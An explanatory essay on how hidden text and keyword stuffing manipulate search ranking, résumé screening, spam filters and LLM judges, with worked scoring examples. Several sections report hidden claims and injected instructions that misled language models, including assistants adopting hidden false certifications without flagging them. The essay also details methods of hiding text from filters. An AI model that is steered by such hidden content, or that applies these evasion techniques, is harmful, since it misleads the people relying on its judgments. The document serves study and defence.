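# Hidden and repeated text as an attack on software that classifies and audits documents

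## How software reads a document, and what hidden or repeated words change

Search engines rank web pages, recruiting systems score résumés, email filters stop spam, and language models summarise or grade reports. Most of these programs work on the extracted text, which is the string of characters that software pulls out of a file. It can differ from the rendered text, which is what a person sees on opening the file. Anyone who controls the file can exploit the difference by adding hidden text, which appears in the extracted text but not on the visible page. They can also repeat chosen words to raise the document's score for those words, which is called keyword stuffing. People often combine the two, because a reader would notice fifty visible repetitions of a phrase.

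Suppose a web page about gardening has 1,000 visible words, and its most common content word (a word that carries meaning, unlike "the" or "of") is "soil", which appears 12 times. The page's owner has also hidden the phrase "solar energy" in it 50 times. Visitors see a page about gardening, but a program that ranks words by frequency identifies solar energy as the subject. The software extracts text from the file, splits the text into words, converts the words into numbers, and uses the numbers to make a decision. Hiding text affects the extraction step, while repeating words affects their conversion into numbers.

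### From file to extracted text

PDF, HTML and Word files store characters separately from the instructions for displaying them. Liu and Ming (2026) explain in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that drawing commands and fonts determine what appears on a PDF page, while text extraction uses a separate path through the file. The PDF standard doesn't require the displayed and extracted text to match. This separation supports search, copying and accessibility tools, but it also means that a program can collect every character in a file without working out whether any of them are visible.

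*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) divides the choices involved in extracting text from a file into selection (which parts of the file to read), interpretation (whether to apply display rules, such as a format that shows 1,000,000 as $1,000) and serialisation (in what order to put text that the page lays out in two dimensions). Hidden text gets in at selection. Li planted a unique string in each place where a Word, Excel or PowerPoint file can hold text, then searched for it in the output of ten widely used extractors. Text from nineteen kinds of place that a reader can't see reached the output of at least one extractor, and text from twelve kinds that a reader can see was missing from at least one. No extractor's output matched the visible document in every case.

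Ordinary files contain hidden text too. In Li's sample of real documents, 7% of 1,000 Word files had some. Of 312 presentations, 71% had speaker notes, which don't appear in the slide show but are returned by many text extractors. Hidden text alone is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

Extraction usually discards the information that would help tell the cases apart. In the tests of *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026), plain PDF extraction located 107 of 126 passages that had formatting such as highlighting or strikethrough, but kept the formatting of none. According to Thienpreecha and Subramanian's *CrackedPDFs* (2026), flattening a PDF to text may also remove the coordinates, painting settings and font data that would reveal a hidden passage. The fifty hidden phrases on the gardening page become a hundred plain words in an extracted text of 1,100 words.

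Software can avoid much of this by ignoring the stored characters and reading an image of the page instead, either with optical character recognition (OCR) or with a model that takes images as input. *AdaParse* (2025) classes this separately from extraction, which returns all the embedded text. Li estimates that text extraction costs roughly a hundredth as much as having a model read page images, so developers may be tempted to use images only for short files. Liu and Ming's results are consistent with this. None of their 25 test PDFs worked against Google's Gemini 3 web chat at one, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked at 120 pages, with the attack on the last page, and the user got no sign that anything had changed.

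### Ways of hiding text

The methods hide text from the visible page in different ways, and software differs in which methods it catches. Liu and Ming built a one-page test PDF for each method and ran it through ten programs that both display PDFs and extract their text. The right-hand column gives the number of programs that displayed a harmless page but still extracted the planted string.

| Method | Why a person misses the text | Programs that returned it, of 10 |
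|---|---|---|
| Colour matching the background | The letters have no contrast with the page | 9 |
| Tiny size | The letters are too small to read | 10 |
| Off-page position | The text sits outside the visible area | 3 |
| Switched-off layer | The file marks the layer as not for display | 6 |
| Covering object | A shape or image lies on top | 9 |
| Clipping | A mask keeps the area with the text from showing | 8 |
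| Zero opacity | The letters are fully transparent | 10 |
| Unpainted text | A setting tells the viewer to draw no ink | 9 |
| Altered font | The font draws one letter and reports another | 7 |
| Invisible characters | The characters have no visible shape or width | not in the test |

Off-page text was the least successful method in the study, probably because many programs extract only what falls within the page. PyPDF and PDFMiner, simpler libraries that only extract text, returned the planted string for every hidden-text method in the study. Different programs can also extract different text from the same file. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) reports that the common tool pdftotext skips text in a switched-off layer, while ChatGPT picks it up.

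Web pages allow most of the same tricks through style rules, which can make an element transparent, push it off the screen or remove it from the display, and email has its own variants. *A Taxonomy of Hyperlink Hiding Techniques* (2013) called the colour trick the simplest and oldest way for spammers to hide a link, and Murray finds it the most common way to hide instructions meant for language models. Unlike the other tricks, an altered font needs no extra text, because it makes software extract the visible words as different words.

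Invisible characters can sit inside a visible word. In *ExpShield* (2024), zero-width characters placed between letters on a web page leave the visible word unchanged. How well these characters survive depends on the format. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025), only 20 of 130 invisible characters stayed unseen in a PDF and could be extracted from it, and only 2 did with the font Helvetica. On web posts, the hidden information remained fully recoverable.

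### From words to a result

Before scoring a document, software cleans up the extracted text. *Automatic keyphrase extraction and annotation* (Guseva and Mitrofanova, 2026) lists the usual operations: splitting the text into words, reducing each word to a base form, stripping markup, and deleting stop words, which are words like "the" that carry little meaning. "The" appears some fifty or sixty times in a thousand words of English, so if it weren't deleted from the gardening page, it could rank about as high as the hidden phrase. None of these operations checks whether the text is visible. The result is often a bag of words, a record of how often each word occurs that ignores word order.

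Keyword counting ranks the words in the bag by frequency and reports the top ones. Guseva and Mitrofanova trace the idea back to Luhn in 1957. On the gardening page "solar" and "energy" each score 50 and "soil" scores 12, so the program reports solar energy as the subject. Thirteen hidden repetitions of each word would have been enough to outrank "soil". A common refinement, TF-IDF, lowers the scores of words that appear in many documents. It multiplies a word's count by the logarithm of the total number of documents in a collection divided by the number that contain the word. This barely helps here. Suppose the collection has 10,000 pages and 100 of them contain "soil". Then "soil" scores 12 × ln(100), or about 55, and "solar" at 50 uses still scores higher unless more than about 3,300 pages contain it. Keyword counting is still in use. *Letting the Data Speak* (2026) uses TF-IDF alongside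 YAKE, a method that also weighs features such as a word's position and capitalisation. People can fall back on frequency too. In an experiment that Guseva and Mitrofanova describe, readers without training in linguistics, who understood linguistic articles poorly, picked the most frequent technical terms as the key ones.

Topic models also start from a bag of words, but they estimate which topics a document covers and in what proportions. *Data Transformation Strategies to Remove Heterogeneity* (2025) names latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) as one of the standard examples. LDA treats a topic as a list of probabilities over words, so that a gardening topic gives high probability to "soil" and "seed", and treats a document as a mixture of topics. The probability of a word in the document is the sum, over all topics, of the topic's share of the document times the word's probability in that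 topic. Fitting the model to a page means finding the shares that best account for its words. The topic of the hidden words therefore gets a share roughly in proportion to how many there are. If a stop list removes half of the visible words on the gardening page, the 100 hidden words make up a sixth of the 600 that remain, and gardening stays the main topic, even though the same attack won the keyword ranking outright. To overtake gardening, the owner would need more than 250 repetitions, assuming all the remaining visible words count towards a single gardening topic.

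An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software compares two embeddings by cosine similarity, which multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. A score near 1 means that the vectors point in nearly the same direction. The program then ranks documents by their score against a query or another document. Inserted words can change the score, but because the network takes context into account, no simple sum predicts the effect of fifty copies of a phrase. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (2024) describes a procedure that adds chosen keywords to a paper's abstract and repeats some of them where that raises the similarity further. Layout can also matter because many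 systems cut a long document into chunks and embed each one. Fifty hidden phrases about solar energy in one spot could fill a chunk, which would then closely match a search for that topic even if the page as a whole did not.

An LLM judge is a large language model asked to score or label the extracted text. The judges in *Illusions of Relevance* (2025), for example, rate how well a passage answers a query, with 3 for a perfect match. A judge bases its answer on the whole text in order, and might well report the gardening page as a gardening page with an odd repeated phrase. Hidden sentences that read like normal content are harder for it to detect, since nothing in the extracted text marks them as invisible. Li hid false claims in a Word compliance report, one of them a security certification, and had four chat assistants and four coding agents work on the file in October 2026. Across the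 eight systems, 65% of trials ended with an answer that adopted a hidden claim and flagged no discrepancy. Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot did so in all ten of their trials, and ChatGPT did so in none. Li's files contained no instructions, so this is not prompt injection, which means text in a document written as an instruction to the model that will read it, though hidden text can also contain such instructions.

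### Adding a false topic, and obscuring the true one

The gardening page adds signals for a topic that its visible text doesn't cover. A writer who wants the software to miss the page's real topic, as a spammer does, needs different methods.

A document's owner can break up the words that matter. If the owner put an invisible character inside each "soil", a program that doesn't strip such characters would find no "soil", and the next most common word would take its place. All six Word extractors in Li's study joined adjacent pieces of a word without a gap, so a hidden negative prefix in front of a visible word can also reverse its meaning in the extracted text.

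The other is dilution, which means surrounding the relevant words with irrelevant text. Its effect depends on what the software measures. Adding 1,000 hidden words, all different, to a 1,000-word document leaves the raw count of "soil" at 12 and its rank unchanged, but halves its share of the text from 1.2% to 0.6%, which could take it below a threshold. People who study email filters use the term "text salting" for adding irrelevant hidden text or characters.

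Research on language models describes the same two aims under other names. *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tested "content injection" and "content obfuscation" against five programs that load documents for such models. The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. That rate is for the loading step and doesn't measure how far a loaded attack then shifts a score or an answer.

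### What the attacker has to know

An evasion attack changes an input so that a finished system misjudges it. Security researchers sort these attacks by how much the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one by someone with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works internally but may be able to submit inputs and see the results. Gray-box attacks fall in between. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and white-box attacks mainly a way to test a system against the worst case.

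The owner of the gardening page hardly needs even black-box access. The owner only has to guess that the software counts words and that nobody checks whether they are visible. More knowledge helps against software that uses embeddings, because someone with a copy of the model can try many wordings and keep the ones that raise the score.

Finding out which program extracts a document's text can be fairly easy. Liu and Ming made a four-page PDF whose extracted text differs depending on the program that reads it, and they used it to tell apart all 16 programs they tested. The method is less exact against a live service, where other processing can obscure the result, so they treat the result as evidence of which family of software the service uses. That may be all an attacker needs to know to choose between off-page text and tiny text.

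## Stuffed keywords in web search and résumé screening

Early web search engines matched the words of a query against the words on each page, and many ranked a page higher if it used those words more often. Most searchers looked only at the first few screens of results, so site owners had a strong reason to write for the ranking formula. *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues, 2006) describes methods in use by the mid-2000s. Some owners repeated a page's whole content several times within it. Others packed the title with keywords, because some engines gave title words extra weight, or ran words together to catch queries typed without spaces. They also put keywords in parts of the page that browsers don't display but some engines read, such as comments in the code and descriptive tags in the header.

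### BM25 and the falling value of repetition

When an engine uses raw counts, every repetition is worth as much as the first, so fifty hidden uses of "solar" earn the gardening page fifty times the score of one. BM25 is a ranking formula that Stephen Robertson, Karen Spärck Jones and others developed from the 1970s onwards, and search engines still use it. It makes each further repetition worth less than the one before. For each word in the query it computes

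score = IDF × f × (k1 + 1) / (f + k1 × (1 − b + b × L / A))

and a page's total is the sum of these scores. Here f is the number of times the page uses the word, L is the page's length in words, and A is the average length of pages in the collection. IDF is a weight that is larger for rarer words, much like the logarithm in TF-IDF. It is the same for every page, so the examples below leave it out. The setting k1 controls how fast repetition loses its value, and b, which runs from 0 to 1, controls how much the formula penalises long pages.

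Setting b = 0 removes the length penalty, and with k1 = 1.2 the formula becomes 2.2 × f / (f + 1.2). One use of "solar" scores 1.00, three uses score 1.57, and fifty score 2.15. The score stays below 2.2 however often the word is repeated. On the gardening page, the last 47 copies of "solar" together add about as much as the second and third.

This removes most of the reward for repeating a word, but a page can still gain from hiding one. A gardening page that never mentions "solar" scores zero for that word, and three hidden copies raise its score to 71% of the maximum. Someone who knows the formula would therefore hide only a few copies, which are also harder to notice than fifty. Fifty copies still help a little, because they put the gardening page above a real page about solar energy that uses the word three times and scores 1.57.

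Setting b above 0 adds the length penalty. The table uses b = 0.75, a common choice, and an average page length of 1,000 words. The gardening page has 1,100 words after its owner hides the phrase fifty times. The last column is for a page of 11,000 words, whose owner has hidden thousands of different words to try to match as many queries as possible.

| Uses of the word | No length penalty | 1,100-word page, b = 0.75 | 11,000-word page, b = 0.75 |
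|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 1.54 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 1.19 |
| 50 | 2.15 | 2.14 | 1.83 |

The length penalty barely lowers the score of a repeated phrase, because a hundred extra words add little to the page's length. It is much more effective against a hidden dictionary, because each word appears only once and scores 0.20 instead of 1.00.

### Compressibility as a test for repetition

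Search companies also tried to find stuffed pages directly. Ntoulas and colleagues took a random sample of 17,168 English pages from 105 million that the MSN Search crawler had collected in August 2004. They inspected each page by hand and labelled 2,364 (13.8%) as spam. The crawler already filtered out some spam, so the real share was probably higher. They then looked for measurable properties that separated the spam from the rest.

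The best single property for detecting spam was how well a page compresses. Compression programs such as gzip, which the study used, replace the second copy of a passage with a short reference to the first, so a repetitive page shrinks more than an ordinary one. The median page had a compression ratio (original size divided by compressed size) of 2.1. Of the sampled pages with a ratio of at least 4.0, 70% were spam.

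Only about 1.5% of all pages were repetitive enough to have a ratio of 4.2 or more, though. Used alone, compressibility caught 660 of the 2,364 spam pages (27.9%) and misjudged 2,068 pages, or 12.0% of the sample, only slightly better than the 13.8% that would have been misjudged by calling nothing spam. The 2,068 errors seem to include the 1,704 spam pages that the test missed, because the paper counts errors that way elsewhere. If so, the test wrongly flagged 364 honest pages, a false positive rate of about 2.5%.

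The gardening page would pass the test. At six characters per word, including the space, its visible text takes up about 6,000 bytes, and at the median ratio it compresses to about 2,860. Fifty copies of "solar energy" add 650 bytes before compression and almost nothing after it, so the ratio rises to about 2.3. Ignoring the page's markup, the owner would have to hide the phrase more than 400 times to reach 4.0. The test catches large-scale repetition, which made sense while search engines rewarded it. An attacker targeting BM25 needs only a handful of copies, which barely change the compression ratio.

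Some other properties caught different kinds of stuffing. Pages with titles of 24 words or more were more likely than not to be spam. Running words together raised the average word length, and every sampled page with an average of ten characters was spam. Keyword lists also lack common words like "the" and "of". A spammer could evade a check for these by repeating one of them many times, so Ntoulas and colleagues also measured how many different common words a page used.

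They expected spammers to abuse the parts of a page that browsers don't show, but spam was more common among pages with a higher share of visible text, probably because spammers didn't bother with design and so wrote little markup. Their measure treated every word outside the markup as visible, which would have included white text on a white background.

Combining the properties worked far better than using any one alone. A set of decision trees, each trained to concentrate on the pages that earlier trees had got wrong, caught 86.2% of the spam and wrongly flagged 199 of 14,804 honest pages, or 1.3%. The trees were tested on pages they weren't trained on, but from the same 2004 crawl, so these figures don't show how well they would work once spammers had learned which properties to avoid.

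### Google's rules, and cloaking

Google's spam policies for web search, in the version in force in November 2026, cover both hidden text and keyword stuffing. They define hidden text abuse as placing content on a page in a way that visitors can't easily see, solely to manipulate search engines. Their examples, such as white text on a white background and text with zero opacity, match methods that Liu and Ming tested in PDFs. Keyword stuffing means filling a page with keywords or numbers to manipulate rankings, for instance with blocks of city names or a phrase repeated until it sounds unnatural.

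Both definitions depend on purpose, and the policy sets no numerical limit on repetition. It lists hidden text that Google accepts, including text in tabs that open on a click, pop-up tips, and text meant only for screen readers. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google finds them with automated systems and sometimes human reviewers, but the policy gives no figures for how many it catches. The policy now also forbids attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in Google Search.

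The third forbidden practice is cloaking, which means sending one page to search engines and a different one to human visitors. Google's example is a site that shows search engines a page about travel and shows people a page about discount drugs. Comparing extracted text with rendered text doesn't expose cloaking, because the two can match on each page. To detect it, someone has to request the same address twice, once as a search engine and once as an ordinary visitor, and compare the results.

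Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, most of them at Google, did this on a large scale about ten years ago in *Cloak of Visibility*. They obtained ten cloaking programs from underground forums, priced from $167 to $13,188, and took them apart. The programs recognised search engines mainly by their network addresses and by the name a crawler sends when it requests a page. The team then built a system that fetched each address as eleven different visitors, such as a phone on a mobile network or a plain robot, and compared the results. It classified 95.5% of 94,946 labelled addresses correctly, with a false positive rate of 0.9%.

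The study found cloaking against Google's crawler in 11.7% of the top 100 results and 4.9% of the adverts for high-risk search terms such as luxury goods and weight-loss products. The rate depends heavily on the search terms, so 11.7% isn't an estimate for the web as a whole. Earlier studies that the paper cites found cloaking in 2.2% of searches for trending terms and in 61% of the results for one kind of drug search.

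### How often applicants hide keywords in résumés

Employers use software called applicant tracking systems to collect applications and often to sort them. According to *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025), early systems searched for exact matches and scored a résumé by how often the required terms appeared, the same rule that web spammers exploited. *The Algorithmic Barrier* (2026) simulates another design, in which a candidate advances if at least 40% of the job's required terms appear in the résumé. Repeating a term doesn't help an applicant pass this test, but hiding missing terms in the résumé does. If the advert lists ten terms, an applicant with two of them can pass by hiding two more, and an applicant with none can pass by hiding a copy of the advert. Newer systems compare meanings rather than exact words, though added text can shift those scores too.

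The best evidence on how common this is comes from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting software company where one of them works. Their detector first used rules to flag PDF text smaller than 4 points or nearly the same colour as its background. A language model then judged whether each flagged passage looked like deliberate manipulation. Together, the two steps flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%.

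Zhang and colleagues call all of these hidden texts prompt injections, but over 90% contained no instruction to a language model. Most were lists of skills, and others were invented experience or requirements copied from a job advert, all of which is keyword stuffing. Nordqvist (2026) repeated the mix-up in *1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools*, reporting that 1% of the résumés contained hidden instructions. Based on the shares that Zhang and colleagues give, about 140 résumés, or 0.07%, contained instructions.

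The practice is older than AI screening. In the half of the data that goes back to 2019, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. According to the paper's abstract, prevalence has risen noticeably over the past one to two years, but the paper's charts show a peak in 2024 and a decline since. The estimated number of such résumés still kept growing because the number of applications grew.

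Zhang and colleagues hand-checked samples of the flagged résumés and estimated that 86% were real cases, which would lower the 1% rate to about 0.9%. They treat their figure as a lower bound because the detector may miss some cases. To test for misses, they inspected 100 résumés that two different detectors had passed and found no hidden text. This is only weak reassurance, because finding no cases in a sample of 100 is still compatible with hidden text in up to about 3% of passed résumés, three times the rate they report.

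Companies' own figures vary more. Entrepreneur relays two that were given to the New York Times in 2025. Greenhouse, a hiring platform, said 1% of the résumés it processed in the first half of the year contained white text. ManpowerGroup, a staffing firm, said it finds hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, around 10% of those it scans with AI. Neither figure comes with an explanation of how the company counted. One plausible reason for the gap is that ManpowerGroup counts all hidden text, including the kind Li found in ordinary files.

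### Whether hidden keywords work

People in the industry disagree about whether white text works. Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic, ManpowerGroup's chief innovation officer, said that it does, according to Fortune (2024), and estimated, without giving data, that it accounts for 10% or 15% of the variability between accepted and rejected résumés. The recruiters in Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* say that hidden text doesn't influence hiring software. Both groups have reasons to discourage applicants from trying it, so I would not put much weight on either. Dartmouth's *The new arms race* (2025) reports that keyword injection has raised résumés' ranks in controlled tests, sometimes by ten places or more, but that hidden text is unreliable because some programs extract it while others expose it or fail on it.

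The measured effect of stuffed keywords depends heavily on which model scores the résumé. For *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) wrote two résumés for a finance director's job, both for applicants who had worked only in the service industry. One was well written, and the other was full of finance terms used in meaningless ways, such as a mention of overhearing conversations about working capital. Out of 100, xAI's Grok gave the well-written résumé 15 and the stuffed one 92, and Mistral's LeChat gave them 10 and 89.5. ChatGPT and Gemini gave both low scores, and ChatGPT described the stuffed one as satirical or incoherent. Webster submitted each résumé only three times per model and used the free consumer versions rather than hiring software. The keywords were also visible, so the test does not show whether hidden ones would reach a model.

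In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested hidden keywords on 150 pairs of real job adverts and LinkedIn profiles. They picked keywords from each advert and inserted them several times into the paired profile, inside web markup that makes text invisible. Language models then rated each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and an attack succeeded if the rating went up. Hidden keywords succeeded between 6.6% and 22.5% of the time in ten of the twelve model settings. The exceptions were GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning, at 82.4% and 93.7%. With high reasoning, GPT-5 Mini's rate was 9.1%.

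Hidden keywords were usually the weakest of the four attacks in the study. Invented work experience, hidden in the same way, succeeded in 16.6% to 46.2% of cases in the same ten settings. This may be because the models look for evidence that a candidate has used a skill, which a bare list doesn't supply. The lower keyword rates may also partly reflect noise, since models at their default settings can rate the same résumé differently on two runs. The test also skipped the extraction step, where a real system might drop invisible text and so never pass the keywords to the model.

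The choice of model can matter more than the keywords. When three of the models rated the same 463 pairs without any attack, one rated 80.3% of the candidates a match and another 19.9%. Three people with hiring experience weren't much more consistent, giving the same rating to only 20 of 61 pairs.

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) summarises controlled experiments in which hidden self-promotion reliably improved a résumé's rank when the candidates were similar and few of them used it, but the advantage collapsed once many did. At a rate of 1%, most applicants who hide text would be in the first situation, provided their text gets through. Nobody has measured whether hiding text gets applicants hired. Zhang and colleagues had no records of hiring decisions and chose not to test attacks on live systems.

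### How recruiters' software responds

The simplest response is to remove a résumé's formatting when it arrives, which Dartmouth lists among employers' countermeasures. This makes white text visible to a human reader but doesn't necessarily delete it, so a keyword counter may still count the words. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) describes a British recruiter, Louis Taylor, who found a hidden instruction to ChatGPT only because he had turned all of a résumé's text black. Barach's software keeps only the text that a browser would display, which should remove hidden keywords. His tests used hidden instructions and a simulated screening model, though, so they don't measure how well it removes keywords.

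Searching the extracted text for suspicious wording doesn't catch hidden keywords, because a hidden list of skills reads like any other list of skills. Zhang and colleagues ran three general detectors of prompt injection on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had hidden text. Two found only 7 and 5 of the 100. The third found 87, but over 99% of the résumés it flagged were harmless. Zhang and colleagues' own detector is based on how the text appears on the page, and hireEZ now uses it in its product.

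Mu and colleagues told the model to reject anyone who seemed to be cheating. This cut the success rate of hidden keywords from 16.3% to 7.9%, but it also cut the share of honest candidates the model accepted from 46.2% to 33.7%. If those rates held for 10,000 applicants, 100 of whom had hidden keywords, the instruction would prevent about 8 successful cheating attempts and make the model reject more than 1,200 additional honest applicants.

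Rules about appearance can also flag harmless text. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 cases that hireEZ's rule-based detector flagged but a second detector, which compares the page image with the extracted text, did not. Forty were harmless, with causes including decorative text in the background colour and fragments of watermarks left by file converters. They also checked 100 cases that both detectors flagged, and all were real. An employer who wants to reject applicants over hidden text therefore has good reason to require both flags and to have a person look at the passage first.

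## Hidden text in spam and phishing email

Spammers hide words so that software will overlook the rest of the message, whereas applicants hide keywords to be noticed. Virus Bulletin's *Invisible Ink* (2003) lists an early form of the trick, white text on a white background made up of words meant to confuse a filter. Its example is a string of rare words, such as "aristocratical", unrelated to what the message is selling. Spammers had reason to add such text because many filters of the time added up evidence from every word they extracted.

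### Adding up evidence word by word

The most popular of these was the naive Bayes filter, which learns from messages that people have already labelled as spam or legitimate. For each word it estimates how often the word turns up in each kind of mail, and it converts the two rates into a weight. The weight is the natural logarithm of the rate in spam divided by the rate in legitimate mail. A word ten times as common in spam gets ln(10), or about +2.3. A word equally common in both gets 0, and a word more common in legitimate mail gets a negative weight. The filter judges a new message by its total:

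score = ln(P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + the sum, over the words in the message, of ln(P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate))

The first term reflects the proportion of all mail that is spam. If the total exceeds a threshold, the filter blocks the message. A score of +6 means odds of about 400 to 1 that the message is spam. The method is "naive" because it treats each word as independent evidence, even though words like "bank" and "account" tend to occur together.

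A spammer has to keep the words that make the offer, but can add words with negative weights until the total drops below the threshold. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, named this the good word attack. They trained a naive Bayes filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and set the threshold so that the filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail. That rate is high partly because users mislabel messages. They also trained a maximum entropy filter, which adds up weights too but sets them jointly to best separate spam from legitimate mail. From the weights, they estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

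| How the attacker chooses the words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | makes things worse | makes things worse | none |
| The most common English words | 898 | 845 | none |
| Words much more common in ordinary text than in spam | 112 | 149 | none |
| Words that worked in tests | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
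| The strongest words found in tests | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

The second and third rows give the best result from four collections of ordinary text. Random dictionary words backfired because spammers were already padding their messages with them, so the filters had learned to associate unusual words with spam. Very common words also appear in spam, so each one moves the score only slightly. The 112 words in the third row came from comparing old Reuters news articles with a public archive of spam, which anyone could have done. They would fill a short paragraph, which a spammer could hide without changing how the message looks.

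The last two rows require an account behind the filter so the attacker can see which test messages get through. Lowd and Meek point out that 100,000 test messages is a reasonable number to send to get 10 million past a filter, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but nine well-chosen words were enough to defeat it because it gave some words very large negative weights.

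Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, had tried the attack on two real filters. They took one very short spam message, added between 10 and 400 random words, and made 1,000 versions at each length. With 100 common English words added, SpamBayes classed 943 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate and was unsure about the other 57. Training it on the original spam message first reduced the 943 only to 735. The second filter, CRM114, passed none of the versions. Dictionary words also worked against SpamBayes, though it took about four times as many, which conflicts with Lowd and Meek's finding. Wittel and Wu suggest that the training mail or the scoring method may account for such differences. Because they used a single spam message, their results show that the attack can work on a given filter, but not how often it would.

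### Counting presence instead of frequency

Suppose a message starts with a score of +6 towards spam, and its sender hides a harmless word in it with a weight of −0.3. If the filter counts every use of the word, twenty repetitions add up to −6 and bring the score to zero. If the filter records only whether the word is present, the score falls to +5.7 and stays there however often the sender repeats it. BM25 also limits the effect of repetition, but more gradually.

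The sender can still hide twenty different words with a weight of −0.3 each, which brings the score to 0 under either rule. Recording presence stops keyword stuffing but not the good word attack. Both kinds of filter exist. McCallum and Nigam compared the two in *A Comparison of Event Models for Naive Bayes Text Classification* (1998), and *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* covers five versions. A buyer who is told only that a product uses naive Bayes doesn't know which version it uses.

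*Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes an attack on POPFile, a free filter that counts every use of a word. POPFile gave a real pharmacy spam a 99.98% probability of being spam, but classed it as legitimate with near certainty after Guillion and Graham-Cumming added the word "one" 1,000 times. "One" was almost neutral, with a weight of about −0.14. The original message scored about +8.7, where positive scores indicate spam, so 61 copies would have been enough. In the filters of long-time POPFile users, between 50% and 80% of the most common English words leaned towards legitimate mail, so a spammer who picked one of them blindly would succeed about that often. SpamBayes and DSPAM ignore the extra copies because they count the messages containing a word. Guillion and Graham-Cumming also suggest capping the number of times a word can count.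 A cap of three would leave the pharmacy spam's score at +5.1.

Repetition can also do damage after the user has noticed the attack. Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent POPFile three spam messages, each padded with 1,000 copies of "thanks", "next" and "end", and then marked the messages as spam, as a user normally would. POPFile learned to treat these words as strong signs of spam. It then blocked a short, genuine email that thanked someone and promised a reply next week, although it had previously classified that email as genuine with near certainty. A filter that records only whether a word appears in a message would have counted each word in just three more spam messages.

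Retraining is the one defence that Lowd and Meek found effective against spam padded with "good words" typical of legitimate email. Drawing on lists of 1,000 words, their attacks made a naive Bayes filter block 63% or 87% less spam, depending on the list, and a maximum entropy filter more than 99% less. After retraining on 5,000 more messages, in which the spam contained the added words, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. The retraining and the test used the same word lists, though, so the result shows only that a filter can adapt to words it has already seen in spam. A spammer who changes lists faster than the filter is retrained would still get through.

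Another defence is to divide each email into segments and train the filter on the set of segments, a method called multiple-instance learning. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, review two studies that found such filters more robust to good words than standard ones. If one segment contains an offer that scores +6 and another contains hidden words that total −6, the whole message scores 0, but the first segment still looks like spam. A sender could respond by scattering the hidden words through the offer.

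### What Cisco Talos observed

Hidden text is still common in malicious email. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, which sells an email filter, tracked it from March 2024 to July 2025. Attackers most often put it in the body of the message, but they also used attached web pages and, less often, the header or the preheader, the preview text that an inbox shows after the subject. The hidden text consisted of single characters, whole paragraphs, or comments in the code, and attackers hid it with the usual methods.

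Attackers inserted extra characters to break up words that a filter might look for. In a phishing email that imitated the bank Wells Fargo, they put random letters between the letters of the bank's name, inside boxes of zero width, so the recipient saw the name intact. A filter that can't find the bank's name can't detect that the message didn't come from the bank. In another email, attackers split the name of the security product Norton LifeLock with zero-width characters. In attached web pages, they placed comments inside encoded web addresses so that a scanner couldn't easily reassemble them.

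Talos doesn't report how much broken words lower a filter's accuracy, but Hotoğlu and colleagues tested a similar attack. They inserted random letters into the words that counted most towards classifying a message as spam or legitimate, lengthening each word by about 30%, and tested neural-network filters on the altered messages. On a collection that included emails from the energy company Enron, one filter's accuracy dropped from 98.6% to 64.4%, and two others fell from over 98% to below 80%. About half of the test messages were spam, so a filter that blocked nothing would have been about 52% accurate. The misspellings were visible, but hidden letters would have the same effect on any filter that extracts them.

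Paragraphs of salt work like good words. A scam that imitated PayPal contained an invisible sentence about a received order, and a phishing email in the name of the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield had an invisible preheader about soup recipes. Attackers also used paragraphs to disguise a message's language. One phishing email that imitated the American tool retailer Harbor Freight had visible text in English and hidden words in French. Microsoft's cloud filtering service, which labels each message with the language it detects, had labeled this one as French. That matters if a filter applies different rules to different languages. The label shows that the hidden words misled the language detector, but not that the message reached the inbox because of them.

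For *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025), Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues inspected 386 phishing emails that people had reported to a French anti-spam organisation in 2024. Of these, 59 (15%) contained meaningful invisible text, often copied from news articles, Wikipedia or ordinary business emails, and 58 (15%) contained long invisible strings of random characters. An email can carry both a plain-text and a formatted version, and another 81 (21%) had harmless text in the plain version, which some filters may read, and the phishing message in the formatted one, which most people see. The most common method, used in 47% of the emails, was to put the message in an image, leaving the filter little text to read.

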